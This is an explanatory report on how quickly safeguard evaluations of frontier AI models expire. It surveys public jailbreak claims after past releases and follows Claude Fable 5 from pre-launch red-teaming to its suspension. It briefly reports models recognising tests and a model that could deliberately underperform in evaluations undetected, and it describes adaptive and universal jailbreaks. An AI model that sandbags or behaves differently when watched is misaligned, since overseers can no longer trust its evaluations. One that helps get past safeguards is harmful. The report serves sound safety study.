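# How quickly safety evaluations of AI models go out of date after release

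## What a safety evaluation measures and why its result can expire

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Before a company releases one, its staff and outside testers usually run two kinds of safety evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including tasks that would help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get that help once the company's protections are in place. The company publishes the results around the release date, and customers and governments keep relying on them while the model is in service.

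*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. AISI, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. An evaluation can be accurate when it is done and still go out of date. A safeguard's durability is how long after release it stays as strong as its evaluation reported.

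### The safeguards on a hosted model

Most people use frontier models through servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, so the developer can place safeguards between a request and an answer. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and a hosted model usually has several.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such stack, for a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI first trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. On Sol and Terra it adds classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or answers. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check to decide whether to block it. Every conversation on all three models also passes through a fast filter that flags biology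 and cybersecurity content for a slower reasoning model to examine. OpenAI also reviews and bans accounts, and runs separate programmes that give vetted researchers looser settings.

Anthropic builds its safeguards on the same principle, "defense in depth," so no single layer has to be perfect. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users, but an attacker who gets just past the classifiers' boundary reaches harmless requests rather than dangerous ones.

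Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, have much weaker protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can easily remove the refusal training and turn off the classifiers, and that the developer cannot repair copies it does not host.

### What a system card reports

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, and it includes the model's safety test results. Many of those results come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission. Red-teamers usually look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards.

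The numbers in a card often describe different things. In the GPT-5.6 card, the main jailbreak test attacks the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production, and OpenAI calls the results directional. Another table covers the monitoring system, which caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set. A third result covers a single jailbreak, the best one OpenAI found in more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches, which it tested on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's repairs.

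That zero covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. The same card reports that AISI, which had more inside information than a real attacker would, found jailbreaks that worked across the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those specific vulnerabilities before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find new, similar ones.

There is no agreed way to judge whether a model's set of safeguards is good enough, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration rather than once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

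### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The attack success rate is the share of a test's attempts that obtain the forbidden output. It depends heavily on who is attacking. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, as few as 1% of the attacks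 in a standard static set succeeded, compared with more than 95% once an automated search could adapt the attacks.

These were mostly single research defences, not full commercial stacks, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work it took. The gap between static and adaptive attacks can also be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest attacks of each kind on a range of defences. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small open-weight model, and 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on another. Still, a static list includes only what attackers knew when it was compiled, so a good score on it is a poor guide to how the defence will fare against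 next month's attackers.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one reusable technique. (Anthropic has also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which takes breadth into account.)

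Testers use different standards for calling an attack "universal". AISI uses the word for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and reports that the ones it has found produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Outside testers of GPT-5.6 had to obtain forbidden output on multiple examples before an attack moved on to longer tests.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker has to do far more work and gets worse results. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, so finding one can undo a favourable evaluation even when finding a handful of narrow ones would not.

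### Four ways a true result becomes false

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, starts from the rule that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period it came from. Under that rule, a result that was sound on release day can stop holding for at least four reasons.

An evaluation result can expire even when the model and its safeguards stay the same, because someone may find an attack technique that the testers did not have. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute gives this as its reason for regular reassessment. Knowledge also carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up techniques over successive launches, and there is no reason to think that hostile attackers don't do the same.

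An evaluation result can expire because the developer changes the deployed system. Anthropic replaced a cybersecurity classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model within weeks of launch and later adjusted the model's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, a month after publishing the original card, and ran new evaluations for the update. Developers do not always release new test results with a change. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put the same dangerous biology questions to four hosted models twice, only weeks apart. The refusal rates of three models changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, one rising and two falling, so their first scores no longer described the systems available to users.

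Better software around a model can raise its evaluation score even if the model itself doesn't change. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's instructions, its tools and the way it organised long tasks, without changing the model. Its score on AISI's set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved set-up could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that the original needed. This result concerns capability, but it also matters for safeguards, because developers match the strength of their safeguards to the danger they have measured, and here the measured danger grew without any new training. Better software also helps an attacker who already has a working jailbreak get more out of it.

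A safety result can expire because other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of an imagined jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. At that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would rate as severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale. The old rating now overstates the danger. Improvements in other models also change what a classifier should block. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and fewer flaws meet that condition as those models improve.

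These changes happen at different speeds. A developer can replace a classifier overnight, while rival tools may take months to catch up. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence from AI evaluations in general also decays at different rates for different systems, and that a new assessment is due when the remaining evidence no longer supports the original decision.

### Results that were wrong on release day

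Some safety evaluation results are already wrong when they are published, rather than going out of date later. The most common reason is probably that the test was too narrow. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions and found one theme on which most of the models answered every prompt. A developer whose own test left out that theme would have published a refusal rate that was too high.

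A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and saw signs that the model knew it was being tested in 3.2% of runs in one test and 9% in another. Those percentages count only the awareness that testers could see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its later model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to do so. This evidence concerns a model's conduct and capability scores more than its resistance to jailbreaks, though a capability score that is too low can leave a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

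It can be hard to tell whether an evaluation result has expired or was wrong from the start. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak three months after release and the developer has changed nothing in the meantime. The same prompt would have worked on the first day, so the claim "This model has no universal jailbreak" was always false. The narrower claim "Our testers found no universal jailbreak in a month" is still true, but the working assumption that an attacker of ordinary skill would fail today has expired. Running the original test again on the current system shows whether the system has changed. If it has not, a successful technique that was already public at release points to a poor test, and a new one points to attackers who have learned.

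### Three clocks

News reports often give the time from a model's release to "the first jailbreak", which can mean any of three events. The time to each needs to be measured separately.

The first measure is the time from a model's release to the first public claim of a jailbreak, however narrow or unconfirmed. This time tends to be short. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who claimed success shortly after that model's launch, though Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The measure reflects public attention at least as much as the strength of a safeguard.

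The second interval ends when a working method becomes widely available, so that people who could not have invented it can copy it. That date probably matters most for ordinary misuse.

The third clock runs from a model's release to the first confirmed universal jailbreak in a heavily guarded domain, such as biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak is confirmed when the developer or a competent tester has reproduced the attack and checked that the output is harmful. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 before release, and that OpenAI worked to close, therefore do not count. Often the record ends before any such jailbreak is confirmed. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and knew of no universal jailbreak as of June 30. Its survival time is therefore at least three weeks, with no known upper limit, which statisticians call censoring.

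### Calendar time and attacker effort

Even those three weeks mean less than they seem to, because the public could not attack the model for most of that time. Anthropic suspended it for all users on June 12, after a US export-control order, and restored access on July 1. Expert testers kept working on it during the suspension.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) argues that the natural variable for deliberate attacks is the effort attackers spend, which includes money, skill and practice on other systems as well as hours. Engineers describe a machine's reliability by its time to failure because ordinary use wears on it continuously, but a secure system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Time still matters for security because the effort attackers spend depends on it.

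A simple model shows the difference. Let A(t) be the total expert hours that attackers have spent by time t after release, and let λ be the hazard rate, here the chance per hour of effort that a safeguard still standing gives way. If λ is constant, the probability that the safeguard survives to time t is

P(survival to t) = exp(−λ · A(t)),

and the average effort to a breach is 1/λ hours. Take a safeguard that needs 200 hours on average. If attackers put in 100 hours a day against a famous model, it lasts about two days. If they put in two hours a week against an obscure one, the same safeguard lasts nearly two years. The obscure model would look far more durable, and its safeguards would be no better. (A constant λ is a simplification. Attackers who share what they learn push it up, and it falls if they find the easy holes first and the developer repairs them.)

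AISI therefore measures its red-teamers' effort in hours of expert work. But a system's owner usually wants an answer in calendar time, such as whether a safeguard will hold until the next model replaces the current one. That also requires knowing A(t), which describes how attackers' effort builds up over time, and Littlewood and colleagues warned that this is hard to find out.

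## How soon jailbreaks were reported after past releases

Outsiders rarely learn how much effort attackers have spent on a model, but they can usually find its release date and the date someone first claimed to have jailbroken it. For the eight prominent releases between May 2024 and June 2026 with usable dates for both, the median gap is about two days. This figure uses the first of the three clocks, which stops at any public claim, however narrow. Most of the claimants stood to gain from the announcement, and outside confirmation is rare.

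### From ChatGPT to Gemini 3

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and users soon began to trade jailbreaks, though the first one has no reliable date. Alex Albert, who wrote a newsletter on prompts, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service* that OpenAI fixed the original jailbreak, and that a slight variation on it later worked on GPT-4. Albert also argued that people could make a difference without scientific training or a job at OpenAI. If so, a working prompt could probably spread almost as soon as someone posted it.

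Many of the later claims come from one anonymous hacker, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. According to a personal blog, apurvns.pages.dev, he posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its launch on May 13, 2024. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reported that Pliny had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release for about a year and a half, each within hours or days.

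xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and the security company NeuralTrust jailbroke it two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. In NeuralTrust's tests, the attack succeeded 67% of the time for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxic substances or chemical weapons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* gives the same percentages, but both articles rely on NeuralTrust's own tests. Neither gives the number of attempts.

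NeuralTrust's attack combined two methods that were already public, one from June 2025 and one that Microsoft had described in April 2024. The attack would presumably have worked on the day xAI released Grok 4. The two days between release and report measure how long it took someone to try known methods on a new model and announce the result.

In early August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Within hours, Pliny announced that he had "cracked" them and posted screenshots of instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, malware and the nerve agent VX. (Gülen dates the release to August 7 but reproduces a post from Pliny dated August 6, so the models must have come out earlier.) Pliny had already used the same basic approach on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

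OpenAI's GPT-5 followed on August 7, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust and the security company Tenable obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, and SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that it was continually making its models more robust against jailbreaks, without confirming or disputing the specific claims.

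Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On December 1, Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) reported that Korean red-teamers had jailbroken the model in an attack that took five minutes, and had obtained material on smallpox, sarin and explosives. The public learned of the attack about two weeks after the launch.

### The 2026 releases

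Reports about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also confuse how long a jailbreak took with how soon after release it was reported. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* describes a test by AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul. The company said it got past the model's safeguards in half an hour and obtained instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. It announced this five days after the release, which the blog dates to February 6, 2026. The five days is the figure to compare with the other releases, since the half hour measures effort. The blog is a weak source because it relays the company's own claim, and Anthropic had not responded publicly when the post appeared.

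GPT-5.5 has the longest gap, at 53 days. OpenAI released it on April 23, 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and the earliest clearly dated jailbreak claim came on June 15, when a researcher known as VittoStack said that his team had obtained chemical synthesis formulas and malicious code, including ransomware. *GPT-5.5 Jailbreak Claims Spark Security Debate* (Black & White Path) reports that security specialists disagreed about whether the claim was technically plausible. Given how fast Pliny had broken earlier OpenAI models, someone probably announced a GPT-5.5 jailbreak sooner, in a post that no news site picked up.

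Choosing a starting date can be hard, as it is for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26 for a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI published the full card on July 9. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* refers to a "GPT-5.6 jailbreak story", but this concerns AISI's findings from before the launch, so it stops none of the three clocks.

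Web searches in early December 2026 found no credible public claim of a post-release jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or for six later or comparable models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Such searches easily miss social media posts, so "none known" in the table below is only weak evidence that no jailbreak was reported.

The public had little or no access to two of these models at first. Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026) reported that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders on September 30 and planned general access after it had improved the safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's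 most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra is the publication date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Release | First public claim | Claimant | Content obtained | Developer's response | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Late 2022 | No reliable date | Users | Various | Fixed the original jailbreak | The fix implies that it worked |
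| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | About 4 hours | Pliny | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | Incendiary weapons, drugs, toxins | None known | None known |
| gpt-oss (two models) | Early August 2025 | Within hours | Pliny | Drugs, incendiary and chemical weapons, malware | None known | None known |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Within 1 day | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Incendiary weapons | General statement | Three groups, testing separately |
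| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | About 2 weeks | AIM Intelligence | Biological and chemical weapons, explosives | None known | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 6, 2026 | 5 days | AIM Intelligence | Biological and chemical weapons | None at the time | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 53 days | VittoStack | Chemical synthesis, malicious code | None known | None known; specialists split |
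| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Within days | Pliny | Disputed | Denied that it was a real jailbreak | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 (preview June 26) | None known after 149 days | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 (staged) | None known after 93 days | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (trusted users) | None known after 66 days | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | None known after 18 days | – | – | – | – |
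| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 2026 | None known | – | – | – | – |

### The median, and the clock it belongs to

For the eight releases with a dated jailbreak claim, the claim came between about four hours and 53 days after release. It came within a day for GPT-4o, gpt-oss and GPT-5, after two days for Grok 4, five days for Opus 4.6, about two weeks for Gemini 3 Pro and 53 days for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's came in the week of its release. The median is about two days, give or take a day depending on when Pliny made his claim about Fable 5.

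That calculation leaves out every model without a known jailbreak claim, which biases the result downwards. If the four such models with dates in the table went without a public jailbreak until December 5, the median for the resulting twelve releases would be between five days and two weeks. Counting the three newer Claude models as unbroken would raise it further. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one interprets the lack of reports about recent models.

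All eight dated claims stop the first clock. It is harder to tell when the second clock stopped, because it runs until a working method is widely available. For Grok 4, it probably stopped at about the same time as the first, because both techniques NeuralTrust used were already public and SecurityWeek judged them simple to combine for anyone who understood them. Pliny also keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts, which had more than 10,000 stars (bookmarks from other users) on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2025, so his followers could copy at least some of his methods without working them out themselves.

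None of the eight claims stops the third clock. The claims about Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 come closest because they concern biological and chemical weapons, but a few alarming answers do not show that one technique works across the whole domain. There is also no sign that Google, Anthropic or an outside tester reproduced them. The third clock hardly matters for gpt-oss or any other open-weight model.

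### Why the true times may be longer

The first claim of a jailbreak can come too early if the jailbreak is trivial or doesn't really work, and the people making these claims have reasons to set a low bar. NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX and AIM Intelligence are security companies, and claims get the most attention during a new model's launch week. Pliny doesn't sell a product in the same way, but his reputation depends on speed. According to the apurvns.pages.dev blog, *TIME* named him among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen gave him an unrestricted grant, and he has done short red-teaming contracts. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* reports that he leads a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency", so he also has a principled reason to publish. Van hamme observes in *Jailbreaking* that security researchers take pride in getting past models'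 safeguards and get media attention for it.

The topic of a jailbreak also affects how much it shows. The claims about Grok 4, gpt-oss and GPT-5 all include instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are a poor test of the safeguards that developers care about most. A developer may rely on refusal training alone for such requests and reserve its classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Even within cybersecurity, Anthropic lists harms that Fable 5's classifiers are not designed to prevent, and a screenshot of one of those doesn't show whether the classifiers work. NeuralTrust's results on Grok 4 fit this pattern, since its success rate on toxins was less than half its rate on Molotov cocktails, but they are weak evidence at best because they cover only three requests and an unknown number of attempts.

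A single success may also be hard to repeat. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard told Axios about a jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images, and supplied a video of it working. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A screenshot of one success doesn't show how often a jailbreak works, and one that works once in fifty attempts is much less useful to an attacker than one that works every time.

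Testers may also attack a version of the model that few customers use. SPLX gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without safety instructions from the customer and 57.1% with basic ones. The higher score is still poor, but a headline based on the lower one would exaggerate how exposed a typical business was.

Finally, failed jailbreak attempts go unpublished, because a security company that spends a week trying and failing to break a new model has nothing to announce and journalists have nothing to report. Models that are jailbroken quickly are therefore more likely to appear in the record. There is no list of everyone who tried, with the dates they started and gave up, which would be needed to correct for this.

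### Why the true times may be shorter

Other biases work in the opposite direction, because a jailbreak may be found before anyone claims it publicly. AIM Intelligence says it broke Opus 4.6 in half an hour, but the public did not hear about it for five days. The bounty company 0DIN reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on the first day. The company sells this kind of knowledge, so its count is subject to the same commercial bias as the claims above, but it shows how a stock of working jailbreaks can exist while the press covers only one.

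Many people who find jailbreaks have reasons to keep them private. A criminal with a working jailbreak gains nothing by telling the developer. Honest researchers may report privately, and developers pay some of them to do so. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge, and Gülen thought that Pliny had probably hurt his own chances of a prize by publishing his results. The more such schemes succeed, the later the first public claim will come, even if attackers find jailbreaks as fast as before.

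Private reports may then disappear from public view. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher and colleagues from the security group SEI CERT described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots in July 2026. In December he said that one of them still worked and that Anthropic was not answering him. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may have judged the bypass harmless or overlooked it. Either way, "None known" in the table's column for developers' responses should not count for or against a claim.

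Restricted access also lengthens the apparent time to a first jailbreak. Gemini 4 Argon's 66 days without a known claim mostly reflect Google's choice of users, because attackers without access cannot demonstrate a jailbreak. The same is true to a lesser degree of the first days of GPT-6 Astra and the preview of GPT-5.6.

### What remains after these corrections

Nobody can reliably estimate the size of each bias, but some checks show which findings depend on them. Dropping the easy topics and keeping only claims about chemical or biological weapons leaves four models: gpt-oss after some hours, Grok 4 after two days, Opus 4.6 after five days and Gemini 3 Pro after about two weeks. (VittoStack's "chemical synthesis formulas" are too vague to include.) The median is three to four days, so easy topics alone do not explain the short times. A stricter check, keeping only claims that a disinterested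 outsider has reproduced, would leave none from this set.

The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger than for the rest, because three organisations separately reported successes within a day. They had similar commercial motives, but all three would have to be wrong for GPT-5 not to have been jailbroken on its first day. Old methods also keep working on new models, as they did on Grok 4 and gpt-oss, where attackers didn't need to find a new method after release. Someone could probably get at least some forbidden output from most widely available models within days, and often on the first day.

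Testers with no commercial interest have also bypassed deployed safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first, but that GAO then obtained information it judged viable for planning attacks. This supports the claim that public chatbots can still be jailbroken in late 2026, but it doesn't show how long after release any particular model was jailbroken.

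The apparent improvement during 2026 is much less certain. The time to a reported jailbreak rose from hours or days in 2025 to 53 days for GPT-5.5, and later models in the table went months without a report. Stronger safeguards could explain this, and OpenAI says, based on its own tests and work with outside testers, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same pattern would appear if developers had restricted access more or paid more finders to report privately, or if journalists had lost interest in jailbreaks. The last explanation is hard to dismiss, because a hacker with Pliny's record had every reason to try each new model on its first day.

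For readers deciding how far to trust a system card, the time to first public jailbreak is mainly a warning about narrow claims. A developer that says its model will refuse a given harmful request should expect a counterexample within a week of release. There is no comparable estimate for universal jailbreaks in the most heavily guarded domains, because people who publicly claim jailbreaks seldom try to demonstrate a universal one, and developers seldom publish the date on which they confirmed one.

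## Claude Fable 5: one release followed from testing to repair

Claude Fable 5 has a fuller public record than any other release. Anthropic published its safeguard tests on launch day. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic then described the repair.

Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, in two forms with the same parameters. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

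Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have the capabilities of Mythos 5, which is far more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

### What testers found before launch

For most of its safeguard tests, Anthropic used a series of hacking tasks that models as capable as Opus 4.6 could usually complete. Fable 5 had more than enough skill for these tasks, so if it failed one, the safeguards had probably stopped it. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it unblocked most or all cyber tasks at once.

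The largest test was a public bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. CyberScoop reported those hours as testing of Fable 5 itself, but the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with a similar set of safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones with legitimate uses. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5 and drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, which made their job harder than it would be for many real attackers.

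Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

Several outside companies also tried, mostly against the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs exploited a Firefox flaw with a jailbreak it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, but needed five days to adapt the jailbreak to the launch version. It spent roughly five more days looking for a universal jailbreak with a published technique and found none. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed.

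AISI made the most progress. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, operating the tools itself, but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned that it had worked on a shortened schedule and had to adapt its methods, so these times should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

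Anthropic predicted that the classifiers would withstand the best red-teamers for several days of non-stop work, but did not promise that they would be unbreakable. Developers rarely publish forecasts of how long their safeguards will last, and this one fits AISI's partial success after two to three days. However, Anthropic was forecasting how much work it would take to break the classifiers, not how long after release that would happen.

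The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on what counts as universal. At launch, Anthropic said that outside organisations had found none for long agentic tasks. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* dropped that qualification and said that no tester had found one, after thousands of hours of red-teaming in total. A stricter reader might say that AISI's jailbreak for single questions was already broad enough to worry about.

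### Three days on sale

On June 10 or 11, the hacker Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 (Opus 4.8, which takes over after a block, may have written them) and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

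The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that Pliny's approach could coax the model into continuing after it had refused, and called this a long-standing weakness of nearly all large language models. Refusal training is a safeguard too, so Pliny probably did get past one layer. Anthropic argued that the classifiers, which guard against the worst harms, operate separately and had not failed. Pliny's screenshots don't show that the classifiers failed, but the evidence that they held comes only from Anthropic.

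On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a separate report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The researchers therefore needed three days at most, though how many hours they worked is not publicly known. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the matter came up in a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House, and that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic.

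### The argument over Amazon's report

The government said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that officials had heard of successful attempts at several companies besides Amazon.

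The concern was presumably that if researchers could get past the safeguards within three days, someone else might get further. AISI had judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, and only the safeguards kept the public from using that capability. Kahn also notes that a model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's software.

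Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned this. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

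Those tests are good evidence about the flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. A weaker model's success on those flaws doesn't show that Fable 5 would have found nothing more in unfamiliar code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but no public test shows whether that is true.

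Katie Moussouris, the order's most prominent outside critic, founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity and export controls. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for repairs to faulty code and then turned the answers into test scripts by hand, over several steps. She argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She added that export controls could not reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which would match Fable 5 within months.

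About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. The letter shows that many professionals thought the order would harm defenders, but it adds little evidence about how serious the finding was.

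Politics made the technical question harder to settle. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have contributed to the order. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order was based on objective security concerns, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

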